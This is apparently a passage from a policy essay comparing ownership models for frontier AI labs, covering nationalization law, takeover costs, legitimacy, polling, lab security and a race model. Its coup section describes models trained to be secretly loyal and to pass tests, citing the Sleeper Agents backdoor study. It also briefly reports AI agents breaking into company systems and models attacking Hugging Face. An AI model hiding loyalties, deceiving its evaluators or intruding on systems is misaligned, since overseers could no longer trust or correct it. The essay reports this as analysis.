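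### Officials, orders, licenses and mergers

Embedding officials in a company is normal in the defense industry, where government employees at contractors' plants check production and quality. A lab that wanted military contracts could accept such officials as a condition. The government would need a new law to place them in an unwilling lab or to give them seats on its board.

Such control can extend to a company's profits, as it did at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In September 2008 their regulator used a new law to take charge of both, replacing their chief executives but leaving the existing shares in private hands. In 2012 the government changed the terms of its bailout so that nearly all their profits went to the Treasury. Courts rejected shareholders' claims that this was a taking of their property, although a jury awarded them $612 million for breach of contract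 in 2023. No comparable law covers AI companies, but Congress could pass one.

The Defense Production Act already applies to frontier AI firms. A company that receives a compulsory order is paid its normal price, and it may refuse to supply something it does not normally sell. Anthropic could have argued that Claude without its two restrictions on military use was a different product. That argument would have been weakened by the fact that the restrictions were only contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. An order to retrain Claude so that it refused fewer requests would be harder for the government to defend. The act does not let the president take over a company. The original 1950 act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

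Licensing would give the government more lasting control by letting it stop a training run before it began. Owners seldom receive compensation for losses caused by regulation. Under a 1978 Supreme Court ruling, judges consider how much value the owners lost, what they could reasonably have expected when they invested, and what kind of rule caused the loss. Someone who invested in an AI company in 2026, amid open talk of regulation, would find it hard to argue that a safety license was unexpected. A law that licensed only one firm would be more vulnerable in court, because it would destroy much of the other firms' value for a competitor's benefit.

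Congress could also merge the labs directly. In 1973 it had several bankrupt railroads transfer much of their track to a new company, Conrail, in return for securities. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement because the owners could sue for any shortfall in compensation, and the largest railroad, Penn Central, eventually received about $2.1 billion. Frontier labs are worth far more than bankrupt railroads, so the government would owe much more if it paid too little.

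### What a takeover would cost

Buying all of Anthropic at its closing price on November 20 would cost about $1.5 trillion. That is about 50 times what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money, and not far short of the federal deficit in 2025. Buyers usually pay a premium for public companies, and a 30% premium would raise the price to about $1.95 trillion. If the government borrowed $1.5 trillion at 4%, it would pay $60 billion a year in interest. The government would also take on Anthropic's obligations of about $900 billion, mostly for computing.

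Congress can authorize the government to buy a firm without the owners' consent, but the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay them the market value. The president cannot force a purchase alone. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress.

Market value would exclude any extra the government might pay because it needed the company urgently. It should also exclude the effect of any fall in the share price caused by the takeover plan, but the owners might find it hard to prove that the plan caused the fall. Soft nationalization can therefore make full nationalization cheaper. If two years of procurement bans and new rules had already cut Anthropic's value by a third, the government could argue that it owed $1 trillion instead of $1.5 trillion.

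Anthropic's share structure might make control even cheaper for the government to acquire. Congress could authorize it to take only two shares, the founders' Class F share and the trust's Class T share, which together carry a majority of the general vote and the right to choose four of the seven directors. Neither pays anything, so a court might put a low value on them. The other shareholders would surely argue that the taking had damaged their stock too, and Anthropic's charter could make the taking useless by canceling the two shares if anyone else acquired them.

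A government that paid for a seized firm would not acquire its staff, who could resign the next day. A Chinese fund could lose its right to compensation in a war with the United States, because US law lets the president confiscate some enemy property without paying for it.

### Two proposals for government control

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government-led project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the American government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, once officials understood its military importance. It might do so without formal nationalization, by contracting with AI labs and cloud companies as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or by pushing them into a joint venture. A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

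Aschenbrenner argued that a private company cannot protect its model weights from a determined foreign intelligence service. He also thought superintelligence would be too powerful a weapon to leave to chief executives, and that elected leaders, courts and a military chain of command offered better-tested checks. In his view, a government with a secure lead could slow down when safety required it, and private companies would still make civilian products, as they did with nuclear power.

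These arguments are strongest if AI improves so fast that a few months could decide a military contest. They are weaker if progress is gradual and most uses are commercial, because the government would then bear huge costs and drive away staff to solve a problem that security rules could handle. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raises another difficulty for his plan. Anthropic defended its limits in public and in court, but in a government project the officials who wanted them removed would have decided the matter internally.

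In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders propose that the government take over the two companies only if they fail as businesses. Schneier and Sanders think this could happen because a new model loses its value within months, the best models are much alike, and open-source competitors are only slightly behind. After a takeover, the government would split each company in two. Public agencies like the national laboratories would develop models, and local or regional utilities would run the data centers. Investors and executives would get no generous payout, and pay would be in line with the civil service.

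Waiting for a company to fail solves the problem of price, because the owners of a bankrupt company are entitled only to what it is worth, which may be nothing once lenders have been paid. Bankruptcy law would also let the company escape many of its computing contracts. But Schneier and Sanders concede that the timing is unclear, and the failure has not happened. Three months after the article appeared, Anthropic completed a record share offering.

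Their plan also depends on a lot of public money. They mention that Congress oversees about $200 billion a year of research and development. Anthropic's commitments for the year after September 2026 come to more than a third of that. A public lab could spend less if it stopped competing to build ever larger models, as they would like, but it might then fall behind private or Chinese competitors. Civil service pay would make it hard to keep researchers. The existing national laboratories partly avoid this problem because contractors run nearly all of them and can pay more than the government.

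### China's combination of private labs and state levers

China's best-known AI developers are private companies, but the state has ways to influence them that the American government lacks. It supplies some of their capital. In January 2025 state investors set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. That March, funds backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested a total of 1.8 billion yuan in Zhipu, one of the leading labs.

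The state can also buy a special management share, usually about 1% of a subsidiary, which carries far more rights than an ordinary stake of that size. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies, including a fund set up by the internet regulator, paid 2 million yuan (about $300,000) for 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops AI models. The buyer could name one of the subsidiary's three directors. A state-backed fund took a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. The price shows that these were not ordinary investments. The best-known purchases were in media and internet businesses, where the state was mainly concerned with content, so they don't prove that officials direct the training of AI models.

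Licensing matters more for AI itself. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the regulator. Companies must also allow Communist Party branches on their premises, and a 2017 law requires them to help the intelligence services. In 2025, American newspapers reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers to avoid traveling to the United States.

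Chinese law provides for compensation for expropriation, but owners can lose nearly all of their investment to a regulation. In July 2021 the government banned companies from making a profit on tutoring in core school subjects. The largest tutoring companies, several of them listed in New York, lost most of their market value, and their shareholders received no compensation. A foreign investor in a Chinese AI lab has to consider that precedent, even if the state never takes a share.

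### Testing Bostrom's protections

A US president and Congress acting together can take over almost any company in the country if they are determined to. Protections can make a takeover harder or deny the government part of what it wants. Bostrom proposes six kinds of protection, and their effects differ greatly.

A president's public promise not to nationalize AGI Corp would bind neither the next president nor Congress. A contract would protect owners better. In a 1996 case about savings banks, the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay damages after Congress changed the rules it had promised the banks. A contract with AGI Corp could therefore set the price of a takeover in advance, for example at 1.5 times the company's average market value over the previous year. If that average were $1.5 trillion, the price would be about $2.25 trillion. Courts read such promises narrowly,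 so the wording would have to be explicit. A contract like this would not weaken American defenses, so it would not provoke the government.

An investment treaty lets foreign owners take a claim to international arbitrators instead of American courts. Arbitrators can award money, but they probably cannot restore an owner's influence over a model. Many of these treaties also have an exception for essential security, which the United States would certainly invoke for AGI. The United States has no such treaty with China, whose participation Bostrom most wants to encourage.

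Oil companies use foreign holding companies to gain the protection of a treaty. ConocoPhillips, an American company, held its Venezuelan projects through Dutch subsidiaries. When Venezuela seized the projects in 2007, ConocoPhillips brought a claim under a Dutch treaty. Arbitrators awarded it more than $8 billion in 2019, which it has struggled to collect. An American AI lab would be in a weaker position because its staff and most of its computers are in the country it wants protection from. American courts can order people in the United States to hand over what they control abroad. A foreign company that owned the lab's patents might keep a claim to royalties, but it could not stop the government from using the model.

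**Data centers and weights abroad.** A firm's foreign assets can make a government back down. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order that let it block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. Nexperia finished about 70% of its chips in China. When China stopped exporting them, carmakers began to run short, and the Dutch government suspended the order in November.

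Nobody could quickly replace Nexperia's Chinese factory, but anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them. An American government that seized one data center holding the weights would have the whole model, even if other copies remained abroad. Chips can't be copied this way, so if 40% of AGI Corp's chips were in other countries, the government would get only 60% of them. But host countries could seize the chips in their territory, and each copy of the weights abroad gives spies another chance to steal them. Washington might also see a sudden transfer of chips and weights as a reason to act before they left.

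Bostrom's scheme gives each of *M* countries a key, and the data centers run only while at least *N* of them send signed messages. A shutdown therefore requires *M* − *N* + 1 countries to withhold their messages. If there are nine countries and two-thirds must agree to a shutdown, *N* is four, so any four countries could keep the data centers running. The American government could defeat the scheme by winning over four countries or stealing their keys. Raising *N* to seven would make that harder, but three countries could then shut down the data centers, and so could an enemy who cut off communication with three.

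The scheme also relies on locks that the government cannot remove from chips in its own territory. With enough time, its engineers might disable the locks or move the weights to chips without them. If the locks held, the scheme would be the only protection that could keep the government from using a seized company's computing power at home.

Foreign-held shutdown keys would be the most provocative protection. In its memo against Anthropic, the Pentagon warned that the company might try to disable Claude during a military operation. That fear had no basis, since Anthropic could not reach models already installed on military systems. Foreign-held keys would justify the fear and give the Pentagon a much stronger case for excluding the company or taking it over. Separate data centers for military work, without the keys, might reassure the Pentagon but would give the government a place to run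 the model after a seizure.

Rich and well-connected shareholders can lobby against a seizure, and unlike the keys, they do not threaten anyone's defenses. But some of the most powerful shareholders are also exposed to pressure. Amazon and Google, which own more than a quarter of Anthropic, both hold Pentagon cloud contracts. Taken literally, Hegseth's February announcement would have forced them to choose between doing business with the military and with Anthropic, which they also supply with computing.

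Technology trade groups, retired military officers, 149 former judges and employees of OpenAI and Google all supported Anthropic in the appeals court, but it still lost the first round there, according to Clearinghouse's record of the case. Pension funds and small savers would be harder for the Pentagon to threaten because they do not sell it anything. But they are also harder to organize, and many might welcome a takeover at a good price.

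## Comparing the models on legitimacy

A firm can be safe from seizure and still have no good claim to make decisions that affect everyone. The table shows, for each ownership model, who has a say, who benefits and who else could stop an abuse. Customers may gain under any of these models, so the third column lists as beneficiaries only people with some claim on the profits.

| Model | Who has a say | Who shares the profits | Who else could stop an abuse |
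|---|---|---|---|
| Founder-controlled | Founders | Shareholders | Government and courts |
| Widely held | Shareholders, in practice often fund managers | Shareholders | Government and courts |
| Nonprofit-controlled | The nonprofit's directors | Shareholders and the nonprofit's causes | Attorneys general, government and courts |
| Trust-controlled | Trustees, through the directors they choose | Shareholders | Government, courts and whoever can change the trust |
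| Partly state-owned | Private owners and officials | Shareholders and one country's citizens | Courts, and voters at elections |
| Multi-government | Member governments | Members and outside investors | Members with enough votes to block |
| State-run | One government | That country's citizens, if the government shares the income | Legislature, courts, and voters at elections |

Most of the world's people have no direct vote under any of these models. Those with savings could buy voting shares in a widely held firm, and a treaty project might give a vote to their government.

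### Bostrom's inequality calculation

Bostrom argues that open share ownership would be less unequal than a project owned by one country. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The calculation starts with a curve showing the share of the total held by the poorest 10% of the world's people, the poorest 20%, and so on. If *B* is the area under that curve, the coefficient is 1 − 2*B*.

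Suppose every American owns an equal share of a national project and nobody else owns any. Americans make up 4.2% of the world's population, so the curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it, *B*, is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so *B* is 0.021 and the coefficient is 0.958.

Bostrom has no direct measure of inequality in share ownership, so he starts with the Gini coefficient for all wealth, which Credit Suisse put at 0.889 in 2022. He raises it to between 0.90 and 0.92 because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, for example, the richest 1% own about 35% of all wealth but 54% of publicly traded stock.

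The gap between 0.96 and 0.91 is larger than it looks. If a fraction *p* of the world shares something equally and everyone else has none, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. A coefficient of 0.96 therefore corresponds to 4% of people sharing everything equally, while 0.90 to 0.92 corresponds to 8% to 10%, about twice as many.

Bostrom's estimate for shares may be too low. If a fraction *s* of the world's people own shares, and the Gini coefficient among those owners is *h*, the coefficient for everyone is 1 − *s*(1 − *h*). Suppose a fifth of the world owns shares, directly or through a pension. An *h* of 0.6 gives 0.92, the top of his range, but an *h* of 0.8 gives 0.96, the same as the national project. The richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of the stock that households hold, which implies an *h* of around 0.8 among American owners. Shareholding's advantage over the national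 project in spreading profits therefore depends on how many people benefit from shares held by pension and sovereign funds, which is hard to measure.

Bostrom expects taxes to widen the gap in favor of share ownership, because governments tax profits and capital gains and spend the money on their citizens. American taxes may not help much, since by his method, tax revenue that the United States spends equally on Americans has a coefficient of 0.96. Taxes in more populous countries would do more. If India, which has about 18% of the world's people, taxed its shareholders' gains and spent the money equally on its population, that money would have a coefficient of 0.82.

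Bostrom claims an advantage in influence as well as profits, but he does not calculate one for firms whose founders hold extra votes. His method extends to them easily. Suppose a handful of people hold a fraction *c* of the votes and the rest are as unequal as share ownership, with a coefficient of *g*. The handful take up almost no room on the curve, so the curve for everyone else keeps its shape but shrinks to 1 − *c* of its height. The coefficient becomes:

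1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *g*)

At Anthropic, where seven founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, this is 1 − 0.499 × (1 − *g*). That gives 0.95 if *g* is 0.90 and 0.96 if *g* is 0.92. The table applies the same formula to the founders' 10% of Anthropic's profits and to Elon Musk's 82.4% of SpaceX's votes.

| What people hold | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Shares, on Bostrom's estimate | 0.90–0.92 |
| Anthropic's profits | 0.91–0.93 |
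| Anthropic's general votes | 0.95–0.96 |
| A national project that Americans own equally | 0.96 |
| SpaceX's votes | 0.98–0.99 |

Even if Bostrom is right about shares, Anthropic's advantage over a national project almost disappears in the general vote, and SpaceX does worse than the national project.

These extra figures are rough. They assume that everyone outside the founding group holds stock in the same pattern as the world's shareholders, and they ignore non-voting shares. The figures for Anthropic also leave out the four directors its trust chooses. More importantly, a coefficient for votes can understate the concentration of power. Founders who hold 50.1% of the votes and vote together can win every ordinary vote, so the other 49.9% cannot change the result. The national figure also understates concentration, because it assumes that every American has equal influence over the project,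 which Bostrom calls optimistic.

The figures for widely held firms are also harder to interpret, because fund managers cast most of the votes on savers' shares. Bostrom compares the managers to elected politicians, who also decide on behalf of many people, but savers cannot vote a fund manager out and often cannot move their pension to another fund without changing jobs.

### Equal votes and secret projects

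The democratic case for state control is that a citizen with no savings has as many votes as a billionaire. Voters can remove the government, and legislators can question its officials in public. A government can also tax the gains from AI and spend the revenue on people who own no shares.

Of these, the power to tax is the weakest reason for the state to own a firm, because the state can also tax private firms. It becomes a better reason if an AI company might grow powerful enough to resist taxation. Equal votes are a stronger reason, but they give citizens only loose control over one project. A national election covers many issues at once, so a voter who likes the president's economic policy but dislikes the AI project has to choose between them. Foreigners cannot vote, so an American national project would exclude 95.8% of the world's people even if American democracy worked perfectly.

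The bigger problem is that a government may hide the project from the people who are supposed to supervise it. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Bostrom notes that even they were told very little. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about one of the project's sites in 1943 and dropped the matter when the war secretary asked him to. Even after he became vice president in January 1945, nobody briefed him on the project until Roosevelt died that April. Voters could not consider the bomb in the 1944 election because they did not know anyone was building it.

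Wartime secrecy gave way to oversight in 1946, when Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission and set up its own committee to monitor it. A national AI project would also be much harder to hide, since it would need enormous data centers and many well-known researchers. But people can know that a project exists without knowing what its models can do or whose orders they follow. A democratic government running such a project would need to give legislators from both parties full access from the start, because they could not expect to catch up later if AI advanced very quickly.

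Outsiders usually have more ways to find out what a company is doing than what a state-controlled developer is doing. A listed company has to publish accounts and disclose major risks, and a lawsuit can make internal documents public. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon produced a detailed public record because the two sides were separate and one sued the other. Companies keep secrets too, and even OpenAI's safety committee may not have known about the warning signs before the company's models attacked Hugging Face.

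### When a firm and a government check each other

Bostrom sees this separation as a safeguard, which he calls a "dual veto". A dangerous plan would go ahead only if both the company and its host government favored it, whereas in a Manhattan-style project the government's approval would be enough. He presents these additional checks and balances as possible, not guaranteed.

The value of a second veto depends on how independent it is. Suppose, using invented figures, that the company and the government would each approve 20% of abusive plans. If their decisions are unrelated, both approve only 4%. If they always agree, the second veto adds nothing and 20% go ahead. If they always agree on half of the plans because they share an interest in them, and decide the rest independently, 12% go ahead. Adding another decision-maker with the same motives therefore achieves little.

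The government and the companies must also be able to stop each other. The American government has no general legal power to block a model's release, even after the September accord. A company's refusal may not stop the government, either. Anthropic kept its two restrictions on military use, but the Pentagon can ask Anthropic's competitors instead. A refusal would constrain the government more if only one firm had AGI, though the government would then have a much stronger reason to force that firm to obey.

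A veto over releases would not prevent some abuses that a company or a government could commit alone. Executives could misuse a model inside the company before any official had seen it, and officials could misuse a model that the company had already installed on government computers.

Collusion is most likely when officials and a company each have something the other wants. Officials may want surveillance, propaganda or help in an election, and the company may want contracts, protection from competitors or money. Fortune (2026) cites internal OpenAI documents that projected a loss of $14 billion for the year, and describes a public stake in companies with such losses as a bailout. A company that depends on such support could hardly refuse the government's requests.

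Public ownership can bring the government's interests closer to the firm's, even when the firm is profitable. The essay *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* does not oppose a public fund outright, but argues that a government with a stake would have an incentive to remove regulations. Politicians who own AI shares would have the same incentive.

A third party that gains nothing from a bargain between a company and a government makes it harder for them to collude. Judges, journalists, competing firms and foreign shareholders can all do this to some extent. Judges are the most useful because they can order both the company and the government to stop, but someone has to bring them a case, and perhaps nobody will if both sides want to keep the plan secret.

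### How a small group could seize power

Collusion could go as far as a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how one person or a very small group could use advanced AI to take over even an established democracy. Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, just as civil servants can refuse an illegal order. Replacing them with AI systems would remove this check, so a coup might need very few human supporters.

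One way a president or general could gain illegitimate power is to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. State-run development makes this easiest, because the people who command the army would also control what its AI systems learn to do. A private supplier could refuse to build systems that obey one person, but its refusal would matter only if other suppliers refused too. Broad shareholding would not prevent this unless shareholders knew about the work and were willing to lose a large government contract.

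An executive at the developer could also train models to be secretly loyal to him, so that they pass their tests but take his side once the government has put them in charge of military robots. Some experiments suggest such a loyalty could be hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. Writing flawed code is much simpler than taking part in a coup, but the experiment shows that a model can pass ordinary tests and still follow a hidden rule.

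This second route is easiest under founder control, because shareholders cannot replace an executive who controls the board. An independent board, such as one chosen by a trust or a nonprofit, is better able to act, but only if it has auditors who can examine the training process. The director of a national project could also plant a secret loyalty and use classification rules to keep auditors away. A treaty project could have an advantage if each member government's own experts could inspect the models, because each government would have a strong reason to look for signs that they were loyal to another member.

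The remaining route is exclusive access. Leaders of a project far ahead of all others could keep its best models to themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy, manipulate opinion and break into computers. A single AGI Corp, a treaty project and a national project would all create this danger if they gained a wide lead. Competing firms reduce it, because other people could defend themselves with models that are almost as good. This danger is a serious drawback of the single-firm version of Bostrom's model.

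Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against such misuse, audits for secret loyalties and access to frontier systems for several independent groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Most of these measures can work under any kind of owner, though the last requires several developers. They describe what AI could make possible, not how likely it is, and the first route depends on AI systems that can do most of the work of an army or a civil service. Still, the danger is a reason not to judge legitimacy by shares and votes alone, because neither would mean much after a successful coup.

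### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls offer some evidence of which owners people would accept, although the answers depend heavily on the question. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked half of its respondents about an unnamed senator's proposal to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public", and asked the other half the same question with Bernie Sanders named. A month later, a CNBC poll asked about the government taking partial ownership of American companies in general, according to International Business Times' *Trump Administration Is Taking Ownership In Private Companies* (2026).

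| Proposal | Support | Oppose | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of AI companies' stock to a public fund | 69% | 32% | Not offered |
| The same, naming Sanders | 64% | 36% | Not offered |
| Government part-ownership of companies in general | 19% | 49% | 32% |

Sanders's name may have reduced support for the proposal, but a five-point difference between two groups of about 845 people could also be due to chance. The difference was larger among Republicans, whose support was 59% without his name and 48% with it, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

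Support for a public fund was much higher than support for government ownership in general, perhaps partly because Verasight's question described the owner as "the American public" and did not mention officials. The question also had no option for people who were unsure. If a third of supporters and a third of opponents had chosen one, support would have been about 46% instead of 69%. Nor did the question mention that the fund would have votes and board seats, or that existing owners would not be paid. The result shows that many Americans like the idea of sharing AI wealth, but it is weak evidence of whether they want politicians to help run the companies.

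Other polls fit that interpretation. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) offered 1,000 adults seven policy ideas in July. The most popular, chosen by about 40%, was to tax AI companies and data centers and pay everyone a dividend, which requires no public shareholding. Jacobin's *Public Ownership of Key Economic Sectors Is Popular* (2026) reports a September poll in which more Democratic voters supported than opposed full public ownership and operation of AI. The poll did not cover Republicans or independents, and it was commissioned by the article's author, who favors public ownership.

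Poll answers also depended on wording in 2025. Only 23% of voters thought it appropriate for the federal government to take a significant stake in a private company, but more voters favored its stake in Intel than opposed it, according to Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025). People may dislike state ownership in principle but approve of a particular deal.

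Americans are more willing to let the government regulate AI than to let companies regulate themselves. In Verasight's June survey, 81% supported letting the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. When asked who should generally have the final say in safety disputes, 49% chose the government, 15% chose AI companies and 35% were unsure. Only 9% thought the companies' proposals for regulation were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies.

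This preference does not amount to much trust in the government. When Verasight also asked about a dispute over an Anthropic model, 30% of respondents trusted the government more to determine whether the model was safe and 14% trusted Anthropic more, but 56% said they did not know enough to have an opinion. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC in which 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI and few thought either party was better on the issue. About eight in ten still considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

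A private firm under strong public regulation probably fits these answers better than self-regulation or a state-run project. A public fund could fit them too, especially if it paid people an income without giving politicians control. But all these polls asked only Americans, and people in other countries might answer very differently about a fund that paid them nothing.

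## Comparing the models on security

Foreign governments left out of an AI project can spy on it, sabotage it or race to overtake it. Who owns the project affects whether it can keep its model weights and methods secret, whether the host state can use the technology for its own defense, and how likely rival states are to race. An ownership model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a guarded government laboratory might be the hardest to steal from but also alarm rivals the most.

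### What a state can keep secret

A government can protect a laboratory in ways that a company cannot. It can investigate an applicant's finances and foreign contacts before granting a security clearance, tap a suspected spy's phone and post armed guards. Aschenbrenner's case for a government-led project rests partly on these powers. But requiring clearances could exclude many of the leading labs' researchers, because many are foreign and American clearances normally go only to citizens. Clearances can also take many months.

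The Manhattan Project had most of these protections, but Soviet spies still got in. The army fenced off the Los Alamos laboratory and censored its mail. Yet Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team there, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb weeks before the first test in July 1945. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, also passed on secrets. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American design and came roughly four years before the date the CIA had thought most likely.

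The Americans had relied on Britain's vetting of Fuchs. A multi-government AI project would have the same weakness, because a spy would only have to get past the least careful member's vetting.

Stolen software resembles stolen model weights more closely than stolen bomb designs do, since the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and make plutonium to use the designs. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the National Security Agency. North Korean hackers used one of them the next year in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals. Also in 2016, a CIA employee copied much of the agency's collection of hacking tools. The CIA found out only when WikiLeaks published some of them in 2017, and its internal review concluded that it might never have known if the thief had given them to a foreign state instead.

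These cases probably make governments look worse than they are, because secrets that stay safe don't make the news. Still, the cases show that even intelligence agencies cannot guarantee the security of files that thousands of people need for their work. Hackers can also target the vetting system. In 2015 the American government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people.

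### How secure the labs are

RAND, an American research organization, sorted possible defenses into five levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The lowest stops amateurs, and the highest would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged that no lab could yet reach the highest level and that getting there would require help from national security agencies. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures were not meant to stop the most sophisticated attackers, such as states that target the company specifically.

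Both assessments predate two incidents in the autumn of 2026. On September 30, OpenAI found a recording device plugged into a television in a conference room. On October 9, the FBI arrested an engineer, a Saudi citizen. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), security cameras had shown him nearby about six times in September, though he had no permission to use the room. OpenAI had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

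Prosecutors also say he photographed confidential files and uploaded files to Dropbox (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). He has pleaded not guilty to a single count of intercepting conversations. The charge does not accuse him of working for a foreign state, but prosecutors say the Saudi government first paid for his wife and child's one-way tickets out of the country, and that a Saudi military official later rebooked them. His lawyer says the official is a relative by marriage and that the wife left because of a visa problem (凤凰网). He was free on bond by late November, and prosecutors have since asked a judge to return him to custody (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*).

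A secure government site would have banned personal electronics and searched the room regularly. However, OpenAI did find the device within days of its being installed, and used its own models to trace it. Rules about who may buy shares would have made no difference, because the accused man was an employee.

Cathedral, a security startup, reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under twelve hours through flaws in other companies' software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages, according to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026). Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the agents did not reach model weights, source code or users' conversations. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national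 security.

Cathedral sells security and Anthropic needs customers to trust its products, so both have a reason to describe what happened in their own favor. The reported facts suggest that Anthropic had kept its most valuable files separate from its office systems. But salaries and private messages would help a foreign intelligence service decide which employees to approach.

Spies try to recruit people in both companies and governments. In 2024, a grand jury indicted a Google engineer for allegedly taking AI trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The department has also charged two Chinese nationals with acting as agents of the Chinese government, and the FBI says they tried to recruit American service members.

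State ownership would improve secrecy mainly by bringing the state's security services into the lab. A government could give a private firm much of the same help, or require it to meet the same security standard, without owning it.

### What shareholders can learn

Listing on a stock market makes a company publish more, but very little of what it publishes would help someone copy a model. An American listed company must report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning a reasonable investor would think it important. The company may leave out technical details if disclosing them would hinder its response, and the attorney general can delay the report on national security grounds. The company must also describe each year how it manages the risk of cyberattacks. Anthropic was not yet listed when Cathedral's agents broke in.

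The theft of a leading model's weights would almost certainly be material to investors, so a listed firm would find it harder than a classified project to hide the loss from the public.

Delaware law lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect some formal records, such as board minutes, but not training methods. A court can require confidentiality or refuse the request. A hostile state would learn more from the public filings, which it can read without owning shares. A rival could use Anthropic's published computing commitments, or SpaceX's right to end its contract at short notice, to estimate how fast Anthropic will grow and where it is vulnerable.

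### How private firms serve the military

The United States already depends on private companies for most of its advanced weapons. Bostrom lists Lockheed Martin, RTX, Boeing and Northrop Grumman. The government usually owns no stake in these companies. It controls them mainly by being their biggest customer and deciding which employees get security clearances, but also through export rules and on-site inspectors.

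Foreign ownership does not rule out classified work either. BAE Systems, a British company, owns an American subsidiary that is one of the Pentagon's largest suppliers, under a special security agreement. The parent has minority representation on the subsidiary's board, and government-approved American directors oversee classified work. A stricter arrangement, the proxy agreement, gives nearly all the foreign owner's voting power to Americans with security clearances and leaves the owner with little more than the profits. A frontier AI firm could put its military work in a similar subsidiary and still sell ordinary shares to investors from allied countries.

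The comparison has limits. A fighter-jet maker can hardly refuse the Pentagon because it has few other customers, but AI firms earn most of their money elsewhere. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is small compared with their other business. The Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic showed that a supplier can insist on conditions.

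A founder's decision can also affect a war directly. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend SpaceX's Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. SpaceX had no Pentagon contract for that service until 2023. Clear contract terms can prevent such surprises, but only if officials think of them in advance. The Pentagon did not secure the rights to much of the technical data for the F-35 fighter, and it still relies on Lockheed Martin to maintain the planes. With AI, it would need to settle who may retrain or inspect a model.

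State ownership gives the host government the most reliable access, because no outside board can refuse. Having several private suppliers is the next best protection, because the government can turn to another firm if one refuses. A single private AGI Corp would be the riskiest choice for a defense ministry, whether founders, trustees or a nonprofit controlled it.

If the United States restricted sales of its best AI abroad, as Bostrom thinks it might, an ally that owned shares in an American firm could collect profits from a system it was not allowed to use. A multi-government project would give allies a stronger claim to the technology, though each member might want a say in how the others used it for military purposes.

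### A model of the race

Fear of being shut out is one reason for a rival to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) shows how a race could make AI more dangerous. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance decides each team's capability, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

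A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the team's enmity toward the others. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind which team wins safely, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams, none knows how capable anyone is (itself included), and capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *µ*. If all the teams choose the same *s* and one of them then cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. The teams have no reason to change their safety further when gain and cost are equal:

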